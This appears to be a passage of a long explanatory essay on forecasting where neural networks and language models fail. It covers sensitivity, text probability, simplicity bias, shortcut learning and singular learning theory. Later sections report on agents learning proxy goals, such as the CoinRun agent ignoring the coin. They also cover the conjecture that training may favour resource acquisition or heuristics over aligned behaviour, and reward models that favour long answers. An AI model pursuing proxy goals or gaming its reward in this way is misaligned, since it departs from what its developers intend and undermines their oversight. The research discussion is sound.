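A forecaster who ranked these tasks by sensitivity would have expected trouble with the 20-bit parity before the 5-bit one. The 5-bit parity is probably hard because the network has to find which bits matter. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 bits out of 100, compared with about 91,000 ways to choose 4 out of 40, and no single bit is correlated with the answer, whereas each relevant bit in a majority vote is.

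Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that a bias towards low sensitivity doesn't directly explain why transformers do well on sparse functions. The two architectures performed alike on tasks with strings of varying length. On two collections of film reviews labelled by sentiment, both again learned functions of increasing sensitivity, but transformers did not consistently end up with the less sensitive ones.

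In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured sensitivity on real data by replacing individual tokens (words, pieces of words, or their counterparts in images) with random perturbations. Transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs and several kinds of image network across vision and language tasks, and lower sensitivity went with greater robustness. This is decent evidence for the bias towards low sensitivity outside toy problems, but the tests measure how models respond to perturbed inputs, so they don't identify which unperturbed inputs models get wrong.

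### Fragile solutions

Researchers have built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but training doesn't find that solution. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the failure by examining how small parameter changes affect such a solution.

Attention averages over positions. In a string of 1,000 bits with equal weight on each, flipping one bit from $+1$ to $-1$ shifts the average by only 0.002, but if the task is to compute parity, that shift has to reverse the answer. Layer normalisation can magnify the shift because it divides internal values by their standard deviation, which is small when the values are almost equal. Small changes to the parameters then have large effects too.

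Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility, or sharpness, as the average squared change in the output when all the parameters receive a small random nudge. They prove that for a transformer whose outputs are always $+1$ or $-1$, on very long inputs and with nudges however small,

$$\text{sharpness}\;\ge\;\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\text{input length}}-\text{a term that shrinks exponentially with width}.$$

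The theorem requires the network's width to be more than 12 times its number of layers, which is true of typical language models. For parity, the first term is 1. That is the squared error of a model that always outputs 0, so the nudge destroys the solution. For majority, average sensitivity grows only as the square root of length, so the bound falls to zero and predicts no difficulty. (At any fixed length, a small enough nudge does little harm. The theorem concerns what happens as the inputs get longer.)

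Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, repeating each run from ten random initialisations. Sharpness rose steadily with string length when the target was parity. It was orders of magnitude lower, and hardly rose, when the target was majority, the first bit or the mean of the bits. In successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

In another experiment they chose random functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and tested them on the rest. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and sensitivity fell as the training set shrank. They then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, and those trained on the learned functions reached flatter minima than those trained on the true ones. The theory therefore predicts that, on inputs missing from the training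 data, a model's answers will match those for neighbouring inputs more often than the correct answers do.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects this account with frequency. It builds on earlier evidence that transformers compute parity by applying an even-or-odd rule in the layers after attention. Attention can easily count the ticks on a form because it averages over its inputs. The later layers must then turn that count into an answer that alternates with every extra tick, so on a form with 100 boxes the answer switches 100 times as the count goes from 0 to 100. Higher-degree functions need larger weights and a faster-oscillating curve inside the network, and the paper argues that this makes the loss rise more steeply around the solution.

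### Writing down the steps

Parity becomes easy if the model writes down the parity so far after each bit. For the string 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each new digit depends only on the last digit written and the next bit, so the sensitivity of a step is 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin prove a general version for any procedure that moves through a fixed set of states. When they trained a transformer to write these intermediate answers, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

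Writing out the steps removes the fragile solution but adds many chances for error. If each of 300 steps is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the final parity is right only about 77% of the time, even though two errors cancel.

Hahn and Rofin's proofs cover transformers that give a single answer and can use the whole input at once, whereas most language models use only earlier text. The proofs also describe the parameter settings near a solution, not the path training takes. But they explain why the same model could fail on a question when it answers immediately and succeed when it writes out its reasoning first.

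### Newer tests of the sensitivity account

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a stronger version of the theory. It proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights will have some strings on which no single bit flip changes its answer. Parity has no such strings, so random weights have zero probability of producing it.

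The same proof also applies to a much simpler function, "report the first bit". Flipping the first bit always changes the answer, so this function, like parity, has no string of zero sensitivity. The theory predicts that transformers will be practically unable to learn it, yet they learn it easily at the lengths people use. A forecaster who applied the infinite-length result to those lengths would have wrongly predicted failure. Average sensitivity is a better predictor here, because it is 1 for the first bit and equal to the input length for parity.

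*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examines what models learn when the labels are right but the inputs contain errors. Suppose an order form has three boxes and the supplier approves every combination except three ticks. If a scanner misreads a quarter of the boxes at random, only 42% of the forms that appear to have three ticks really had them, assuming all combinations are equally common. The best rule for the scanned forms is therefore to approve them all. The paper calls this kind of simplified rule a trap function. In its experiments, transformers moved towards the trap function and did not learn the true rule. LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, but because they overfitted the training data. Several commonly studied functions have no trap, and transformers learned these despite the noise.

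Both papers work with strings of bits. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) measured how much each token influenced the output of real language models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B) on sequences of 256 tokens. Between 5 and 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half. The first and last tokens had the most influence. A standard theorem based on average sensitivity allows up to 1,024 influential tokens, which is no restriction on a text of 256.

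Haris and colleagues propose a different measure, noise stability, which is how closely a model's output matches the original when all the tokens are disturbed together. For a function of bits, if each single-bit term keeps 90% of its value under the noise, a term of degree 20 keeps only about 12%, so stability shows how much of the function lies in high-degree terms. They used it to calculate that terms of degree 15 or more make up at most about 2% of RoBERTa's output, and less for GPT-2 and Gemma. An estimate from average sensitivity would have put the limit for RoBERTa at 19%.

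These models seem to be simple functions of their inputs in this sense. But they are small by current standards, and the measurements again describe the models' behaviour without comparing it with correct answers. As with the kernel formulas, a forecaster would also need to know the target, whose sensitivity is hard to work out for a prompt like "summarise this contract".

### The order in which models learn statistics

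Another line of work studies what a model has learned at each stage of training. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier and later learn more complex functions. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) applied the idea to the statistics of the inputs.

For text, the simplest statistic is how common each token is (a unigram model). A bigram model adds which token tends to follow which, and longer n-grams use more of the preceding tokens. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested the order in which models learn these statistics, using Pythia, a family of language models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters with copies saved throughout training. The study built n-gram models from Pythia's training text, generated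 sequences from them, and measured how well each saved copy predicted those sequences. A copy that has learned bigram statistics but little else should predict the bigram sequences well.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that different kinds of model go through similar behavioral phases during training. It cites a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, who trained a small GPT-2 model from five random seeds and found that its predictions resembled unigram statistics first and those of longer n-grams later.

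This is a reasonable guide to the errors of a half-trained model, which should fail where distant words change the prediction that the last few words suggest. It is less useful for a finished model, which has learned far more than n-grams. To predict that model's errors, a forecaster would have to guess which patterns were still too complex, or too rare in the data, for it to have learned when training stopped.

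### Predicting errors from probability

A simpler approach starts from what developers train language models to do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that predicting the next word of internet text should leave traces even when someone uses the model as a calculator or a codebreaker. They made three predictions for tasks with a single correct answer:

- models will do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones
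- they will do better when the correct output is a likely piece of text
- they will also do better when the input is likely, but this effect will be weaker.

The argument for the output effect uses Bayes' rule. The model needs the output with the highest probability given the input, and

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

In a cipher, only one sentence matches the coded message, so the first factor should be enough to identify it. But a trained network only estimates that factor. Suppose its estimate favours the right sentence over a rival by 20 to 1, while the rival is 100 times as likely to appear in ordinary English. The network then favours the rival by 5 to 1.

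Input probability, by contrast, matters mainly when the task requires information about the particular input, such as the coded form of a rare word. McCoy and colleagues expected such cases to be less common, so they predicted a weaker effect.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. For the sentences, they took likely ones from a news site, made less likely ones by swapping in improbable words of the same length, and shuffled those to get very unlikely ones. GPT-4's results included these:

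| Task | What varied | Accuracy, likelier case | Accuracy, less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Output sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Output sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the rules | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a shift cipher | Input sentence | 21% | 11% |

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when given the same sentence in a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

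Sensitivity could not have predicted that difference, because each letter of the answer depends on one letter of the code whichever shift is in use. The shifts differ in how much training data covers them, so data density is a closer analogue from the theory of curves. McCoy and colleagues' method is also practical, because a forecaster can estimate how common a task or sentence is before training a model, without knowing anything about the model's minima. However, the method only ranks cases and can't predict the size of the gap between 51% and 13%.

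GPT-4 answered these questions without reasoning in writing first. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

The effect of task rarity mostly disappeared in o1. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9%) almost as well as from the first letters (100%). Because scores this high could hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones,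 which suggests that the second-letter task was harder for it even though it got nearly all of the answers right.

The improvement is roughly what one would expect from Hahn and Rofin's argument, since written steps break a procedure into simple pieces. But the model still preferred likely sentences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it may favour probable text within each step, or lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer.

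### Matching demands to abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) predicts whether a model will succeed on individual questions without using a theory of training. It rates how much of each ability a question requires and compares those ratings with the model's abilities.

*Scales++* (2025), which builds on this method, describes 18 rating scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and social understanding. GPT-4o reads each question with a detailed rubric and scores it from 0 to 5 on each scale.

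As a simplified example, suppose a model answers half the questions correctly when the demand for quantitative reasoning is 4, and half when the demand for spatial reasoning is 2. The model should then be likely to succeed on a question that rates 3 for quantitative and 1 for spatial reasoning, but likely to fail on one that rates 1 and 4. The full method uses a separate predictor, called an assessor, trained on the demand ratings to estimate the chance of success on new questions. The 2025 study reports that the assessor predicts well both on questions like those it was trained on and on new tasks and benchmarks.

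The method can cover questions that nobody could write down as functions of bits. But it needs a record of the model's successes and failures, so it can predict how an existing model will do on new questions but can't be used before training. It also works only if the scales include whatever makes a question hard for the model, and they may not, because its designers chose abilities that are meaningful to people.

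### What the best models still get wrong

By late 2026 the best models rarely fail on simple questions, so the errors that remain are a demanding test for all of these predictors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. At least three of four people had solved each original. At least one model had failed each prompt during development, so the error rates describe known weak spots rather than everyday use.

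Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt six times to 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The top five got 96% to 98% of individual answers right. On a stricter score, the chance of getting four answers right on every prompt in a family (16 answers in all), the same five averaged 85.8%.

The best of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on whole families. Its errors were concentrated on about a dozen prompts that it almost always failed, so for this model, at least, there was a pattern to predict. If the errors had fallen at random, it would have scored only about 70% on families. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from prompts on which its answers varied.

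Another language model sorted the wrong answers by cause, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions, directions and paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). In 8%, the tested model missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to an altered riddle.

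McCoy and colleagues' account fits the altered riddles very well. When a riddle's wording has changed only slightly, a model biased towards likely text will still give the textbook answer, because that answer is likely text. A forecaster in 2023 could have predicted this group of failures. But they are a small share of the failures that remain, and the probability of text does little to explain errors on a photograph of overlapping keys.

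Sensitivity predicts counting errors somewhat better. Adding one object always changes the exact count, so exact counting is as sensitive as parity, while a rough count changes very little. A learner that prefers insensitive functions should therefore get the number nearly right, and in 173 of 303 miscounts the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. This is only suggestive, because Kelly and colleagues did not measure sensitivity and a person counting carelessly would also tend to miss by one.

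The effect of extra reasoning also fits Hahn and Rofin's account in part. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its consistent success on mathematical and algorithmic families rose from 55% to 97.5%. On visual families it rose only from 67% to 70%. Over the 18 models, more reasoning added about 26 points on rearranging strings of symbols and 2 points on counting objects. Written steps can simplify a procedure, but they probably can't restore a detail that the model failed to take in from the picture. (The gain varied a lot between models, and Gemini 4 Neon did no better with more reasoning.)

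Demand profiles would probably have missed most of these failures. The questions are easy by human standards, so the profiles would predict that a model capable of advanced mathematics would pass nearly all of them. That prediction would be right on average but wouldn't help find the exceptions. None of the 16 scales that *Scales++* lists is specifically about reading images. Human difficulty was also a misleading guide. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of $-0.64$. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

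One simple baseline is to expect more errors on prompts with pictures. These prompts made up 58% of the total but produced at least 73% of the wrong answers, so a wrong answer was about twice as likely on them as on text-only prompts. When used to predict whether a single answer will be wrong, this rule has an AUROC of at least 0.58, only a little better than guessing.

A good error map would have to distinguish between prompts that look almost alike. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family of four prompts, it usually failed on only one of them and solved the other three every time. Different models often failed on the same prompt. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together produced 11 failures. All four require the same skill, so a forecast based on the type of task would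 treat them alike.

Because models from different companies share these failures, a record of where earlier models failed might be the best guide to where the next one will fail. Kelly and colleagues used such a record to choose their prompts, and most of the models they tested were released afterwards. But they kept only prompts that an earlier model had failed, so their results can't show how much better than chance the record predicts new failures.

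## What a network learns when the training signal is ambiguous or wrong

A network can fit its training signal perfectly and still depart from the intended target if the signal is ambiguous or wrong. If every drum order in the supplier's records came from the same customer, the clerks' marks would fit "approve drums" and "approve this customer" equally well, and only inductive bias would determine which rule the network learned. The signal would be wrong if the clerks refused drums by mistake.

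### An agent that ran past the coin

The standard example of an ambiguous signal comes from the agent described earlier, which was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained it on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got through the levels competently but generally ignored the coin.

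An agent that ignores the coin will still reach it by chance fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage came from avoiding lava and monsters rather than from seeking out the coin.

Langosco and colleagues expected this kind of result. They argued that agents would learn goals that correlate with the reward in training and are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they use simpler features or yield reward more often. They then designed games in which such a substitute existed. But their argument was too general to predict which substitute an agent would learn. Both "go right" and "go to the wall" fit it, so the researchers had to run another experiment to tell them apart. They made the end wall permeable, and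 the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to these values. So two components trained together on the same levels had learned different substitutes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues attributed this, after the fact, to different inductive biases.

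No one had a formula for how much contrary evidence would fix the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels reduced it greatly. Shah and colleagues, who ran the Gopher experiment described earlier, found that spreading the coin over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze game, an agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept heading for the corner until the region containing the cheese was quite large, which surprised the researchers.

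In two other games, agents learned different kinds of substitute goals. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes where keys were scarce. Given plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. These results recurred across random seeds, so they reflect a consistent bias that someone with the right theory could have predicted.

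### One simple feature beats 249 complex ones

Supervised learning allows cleaner tests because researchers can build the competing rules into the data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, the boundary needs four pieces.

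When a one-piece feature and a three-band feature each predict the label perfectly, a trained network with one hidden layer provably relies almost entirely on the one-piece feature. Its weights on that feature are larger than its weights on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

In the experiments, networks also relied only on the simple feature. To see which features a network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values between examples. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but didn't change when they shuffled all the five-band features, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. Four standard image networks likewise used only the digit in pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, although one of them could classify the photographs alone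 with 95.4% accuracy.

Spectral bias predicts that the network will learn the simple feature before the complex ones, since a rule that alternates along a feature has a higher frequency than one that changes once. It doesn't predict that the network will *never* learn the complex features. A likely reason it never does is that, with the usual classification losses, examples the network already classifies confidently contribute almost nothing to further training. Once the network can classify nearly all the examples confidently using the simple feature, little error is left to drive learning of the complex ones.

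Networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate than the others. In one dataset it could predict only 95% of labels, while each of the seven-band features could predict all of them. Networks reached 100% test accuracy when trained without the simple feature, but only about 95% when trained with it. The networks trained with it had a training accuracy of 98% or more, so they had memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that fit them.

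In these datasets the researchers decided what counted as a feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier experiments used partly artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. The paper gives a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. A forecaster working with real data has to come up with candidate features first.

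### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The paper calls a feature a shortcut if it is more available but less predictive than the feature the developers want the network to use.

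In their artificial datasets, each of the two features is a number drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. A larger $\mu$ makes the feature more predictive. The researchers multiplied each feature by a scale $a$ before adding it to the input, so that a larger $a$ made it more available. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier, which also partly relies on a shortcut when the two features are correlated.

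When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear networks.

A kernel calculation for wide two-layer networks agrees. It finds no availability bias in linear networks, but a ReLU network is biased towards the more available feature when that feature also has the larger value of $a\mu$. For a shortcut that is right 85% of the time ($\mu=1.04$) and an intended feature that is right 90% of the time ($\mu=1.28$), the bias should switch to the shortcut when its scale is about 1.24 times that of the intended feature. The theory predicts the direction of the bias but not its strength, because the network's sensitivities to the two features first differ in the ninth derivative. It also assumes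 tightly packed classes and uses an approximate kernel.

The image tests were closer to advance predictions. Hermann and colleagues guessed that networks favour backgrounds over objects because backgrounds cover more of the picture. In synthetic pictures of a circle and a square, the image network ResNet-18 did rely more on whichever shape was larger. In pictures of land birds and water birds, cropping the background, blanking out patches of it or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown in the wrong habitat.

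Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found another source of shortcuts, namely the number of training examples that contain them. They analysed linear networks on clustered data. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from zero, a cluster that holds a share $\pi$ of the data has an eigenvalue of $\pi+\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. After training, the size of the weight on its direction is

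$$\frac{\pi}{\pi+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose 95% of the examples contain the shortcut and 5% don't:

| Variance within clusters | Final weight, 95% cluster | Final weight, 5% cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

When the clusters are spread out, the network learns the shortcut faster, and the shortcut keeps more influence after training. When the clusters are tight, the network still learns the shortcut first, but the rarer direction catches up. This helps explain why Hermann and colleagues, whose proof assumed tight clusters, found linear networks unbiased in theory.

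Lim and colleagues also measured how closely labels align with the leading eigenfunctions of a real network's kernel. On bird pictures and on celebrity portraits sorted by hair colour, labels based on the shortcut aligned better than the true labels. But they had found those shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so they were using the measure to explain a known result. To make a prediction, someone would have to list possible shortcuts, score them before training and commit to the ranking. Even then, the measure could miss some shortcuts, because as a cluster gets farther from zero, its eigenvalue rises but its influence on the final output can fall.

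### When a simpler, worse solution wins

None of these results shows how much data it takes for training to favor a more accurate rule. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a formula for this, and *You Are What You Eat* applies the theory to AI alignment.

The theory describes Bayesian inference, where the learner doesn't settle on one set of parameters but assigns a probability to every possible setting and updates those probabilities as data arrive. After $n$ examples, the probability of a small region around a solution $u$ is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

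$$F \approx n\,\ell(u)+\lambda(u)\log n.$$

Here $\ell(u)$ is the average loss and $\lambda(u)$ is the local learning coefficient, which measures the solution's complexity. The coefficient is low if many nearby parameter settings work almost as well. The volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller cuts this volume tenfold if $\lambda=1$ and a thousandfold if $\lambda=3$.

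Now compare a simple solution with one that is more accurate but more complex. The learner prefers the simple one as long as

$$n\times(\text{loss gap})\;<\;(\text{complexity gap})\times\log n.$$

With a loss gap of 0.001 and a complexity gap of 100, the left side is 1,000 and the right side about 1,380 at a million examples, so the simple solution is more probable. At two million, the two sides are 2,000 and about 1,450, and the accurate solution is more probable. The crossover is near 1.4 million examples, and it is sharp because the probabilities depend exponentially on the difference between the two sides. Near that point, 1% more data multiplies the odds in favour of the accurate solution by about half a million.

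For the supplier, the simple solution might leave out the drum rule. If that costs one extra unit of loss on each drum order and nothing on other orders, the loss gap is just the share of orders that are drums. With the same complexity gap of 100 (an arbitrary figure), the formula gives:

| Share of drum orders | Orders needed for the drum rule to win | Drum orders among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 117,000 | 1,170 |
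| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 million | 1,420 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16.6 million | 1,660 |

The number of counterexamples therefore matters far more than their share of the data. This may be why placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels helped the coin agent so much, since 2% of a large training set is many levels. If there are no counterexamples, the loss gap is zero and the network learns the simple solution no matter how much data there is.

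### From Bayes to gradient descent

Developers train networks by following one path of gradient descent rather than by Bayesian inference, and that path need not end at the most probable parameters. *You Are What You Eat* hypothesises that the solutions gradient descent favours change over training steps much as those a Bayesian learner favours change with more data, and it points to supporting experiments. In one, small transformers trained on regression problems first approached a solution that generalised, which had a lower estimated coefficient, and later settled on one that memorised.

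Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They predicted that training would move between plateaus through sudden improvements, and that the local learning coefficient would rise at each one. They tested this on a grid where a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese was often in the top left corner and otherwise could be anywhere.

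The mouse first learned to go up or left at random, which always leads to the corner. Next it still headed for the corner, but went through the cheese when that required no detour. Finally it went straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese was. Over 25 training runs, the average estimated coefficients for these stages were about 28, 126 and 329. Stopping training early would have produced a mouse that seeks the corner, much like the coin agent.

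Both predictions came true, but they concern the shape of training, not the content of its stages. The theory did not predict that the middle stage would be "go to the corner by way of the cheese", and some settings skipped that stage entirely. The coefficients came from networks that were already trained, so nobody could have put them into the formula beforehand. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship between the Bayesian learner and gradient descent an open problem, and their proofs require an environment that responds to actions with little or no randomness.

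Evidence from other small models is mixed. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) measured how the coefficient grows with problem difficulty in several families of simple networks. Some results matched known scaling laws, and others deviated from the theory.

Extending this to alignment is even more speculative. *You Are What You Eat* argues that following a long specification of human values, with all its exceptions, probably requires a more complex solution than a heuristic that agrees with it on most training inputs. Training could then stay with the heuristic even if aligned behaviour fits the data best. Elliott and colleagues add that "acquire resources" may be simpler to represent than many strategies tailored to different tasks. These conjectures are reasonable, but nobody can yet estimate either side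 of the inequality for a large language model.

The paper considers two objections to its programme. The first is that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for machine learning so far. The paper replies that early steam engines also came from tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed engines to extreme pressures and people died in accidents. The analogy shows that theory can become necessary, but not that this theory will be the right one. The second objection is that networks may be too complicated to understand, so effort should go into guardrails and policy. The paper points to recent success in finding interpretable structure inside language models, but concedes that the understanding needed for safety may well be out of reach. For forecasting, I think a more immediate problem is that the formula compares only solutions that someone has already identified.

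### Which mistakes a network copies first

When the signal is wrong, the constant-kernel theory gives a more direct prediction. Write the signal as the target plus a mistake, and split both into the kernel's eigenfunctions. Let $v_i$ be the target's coefficient on pattern $i$ and $e_i$ the mistake's. A network that starts from zero and trains for time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$ has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ of their sum. Subtracting the target leaves

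$$\text{error in pattern } i \;=\; -\,e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,v_i\;+\;\bigl(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\bigr)\,e_i.$$

The first term is the part of the target that the network hasn't learned yet, and the second is the part of the mistake that it has copied. Suppose the clerks set the cut-off for large orders too high, which is a simple mistake with an eigenvalue of about 1, and also make erratic slips with eigenvalues of about 0.01:

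| Learning rate × time | Simple mistake copied | Erratic mistakes copied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 10 | practically all | 10% |
| 100 | practically all | 63% |
| 1,000 | practically all | practically all |

Stopping at 10 would remove most of the slips but leave the wrong cut-off intact. It would also remove most of any correct rule with an eigenvalue of 0.01, such as the drum exception, because the kernel does not distinguish true patterns from false ones.

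If random mistakes on $n$ training examples are independent and equally variable, they spread evenly over all $n$ patterns on average. A network that has learned only the leading $m$ patterns has therefore copied about $m/n$ of the mistakes' total squared size, or 1% with 50,000 examples and 500 learned patterns. A systematic mistake can lie entirely within those 500 patterns, in which case the network copies all of it.

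### Tests with wrong labels

The broad prediction about random mistakes holds up well. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared networks trained on real images with networks trained on random labels or random inputs, training each kind from 100 different starting points for one pass through the data. With real data, the networks consistently got certain examples right and others wrong, which suggests they had learned shared patterns. With random data, examples differed much less in difficulty. Networks also took longer to fit random data, and the time grew faster with dataset size than it did for real data.

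This finding was experimental and had no derivation. A theory of training dynamics does exist for deep networks without activation functions, and *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) cites it as showing that these networks memorise noisy patterns late in training. Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with waves added to digit labels, described earlier, supports the other half of the prediction, since their networks learned the slowly varying noise along with the digits.

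In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to find the largest number of connections at any node of a graph, using an architecture well suited to the task, and added a random number to every training label. The network's test error was low when the added numbers averaged zero but large when they averaged 10. The theory predicts this, because a constant offset is about the simplest mistake possible. A linear model trained on the network's internal representation with a few clean labels could still recover the right answers, so copying a simple mistake doesn't necessarily stop a network from learning the rest of the task.

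Many methods for training on unreliable labels assume that networks fit the correct labels first. Li and colleagues observe that these methods work less well on realistic mistakes, which depend on the class or the input, than on random ones. A labeller who mistakes every wolf for a husky is following a rule, which the network can learn early. How early it does so depends on the architecture. Li and colleagues found that a leading method of this kind helped greatly when the network suited the task, but barely helped or did harm when it didn't.

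Because most of this evidence comes from artificial labelling errors, *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) introduced a benchmark of wrongly labelled images from the web. Each label was checked by hand so that researchers could control the share of errors.

Even for random mistakes, the theory explains more about when a network memorises them than about how it then classifies nearby inputs. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) trained networks until they had memorised the same random labels perfectly, and the networks still differed substantially on new images. A forecaster could therefore say which training labels a network would memorise, but not how it would classify images near the training examples.

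### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. To study this, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, a method called weak-to-strong training. They hope the strong model will learn the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes.

The kernel theory gives little reason to hope that a student will recover what its teacher missed if the two have the same biases. A teacher with limited data recovers only a fraction of each pattern, say 90% of an easy one and 10% of a hard one. Its labels are a smoothed version of the target, and a student that fits them perfectly learns the same smoothed version. The student can average out the teacher's random errors, but more of these labels won't restore the missing detail. Hahn and Rofin's experiments on strings of bits are consistent with this,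 since new transformers reached flatter minima when trained on the rules that earlier transformers had learned than when trained on the true rules. A network's mistakes may therefore be especially easy for a similar network to copy.

Pretraining changes which rules are simple for a student network. If the student already represents the difference between good and bad answers, the correct rule may be easier for it to learn than the teacher's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2023 that strong language models trained on a weaker model's labels consistently did better than the weaker model, but fell well short of their full abilities. This result is compatible with the theory, but forecasting it would have required knowing the student's kernel and the form of the teacher's mistakes.

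### Reward models that like long answers

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's replies. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of replies, then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. Reward models often favour longer replies or replies with lists. The training signal from human choices may be ambiguous, because longer replies are often better, or wrong, because people sometimes choose the longer reply when it isn't better.

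Length is easy to compute and present in every comparison, so theories of simplicity and availability both imply that a reward model should learn to use it. Elliott and colleagues argue from singular learning theory that training should favour "longer is better" if it fits the human choices almost as well as a complex notion of quality. But researchers had already found the length bias by then, so the argument explains the bias but did not predict it.

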